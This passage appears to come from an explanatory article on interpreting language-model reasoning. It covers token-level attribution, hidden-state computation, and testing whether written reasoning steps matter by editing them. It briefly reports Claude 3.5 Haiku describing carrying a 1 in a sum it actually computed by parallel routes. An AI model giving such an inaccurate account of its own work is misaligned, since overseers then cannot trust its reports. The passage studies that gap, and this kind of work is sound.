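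That attribution explains one token and takes all the earlier text as given. To find out why the model wrote "Lennon", a researcher needs a second attribution, with a different target and a different total. A solution of 500 tokens has 500 such predictions, and a researcher can't simply add their shares together. Each prediction can also depend on more than the written words, because attention heads read the hidden states at earlier positions, which may hold results that the model never wrote down.

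The written order may not match the internal order either. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying a 1 in a sum that it had worked out by parallel routes. A reader can test a written step without access to the model's activations by editing the text and letting the model continue. If someone changes "John Lennon" to "George Harrison" and the model still answers "Yoko Ono", the answer did not depend on the written name.
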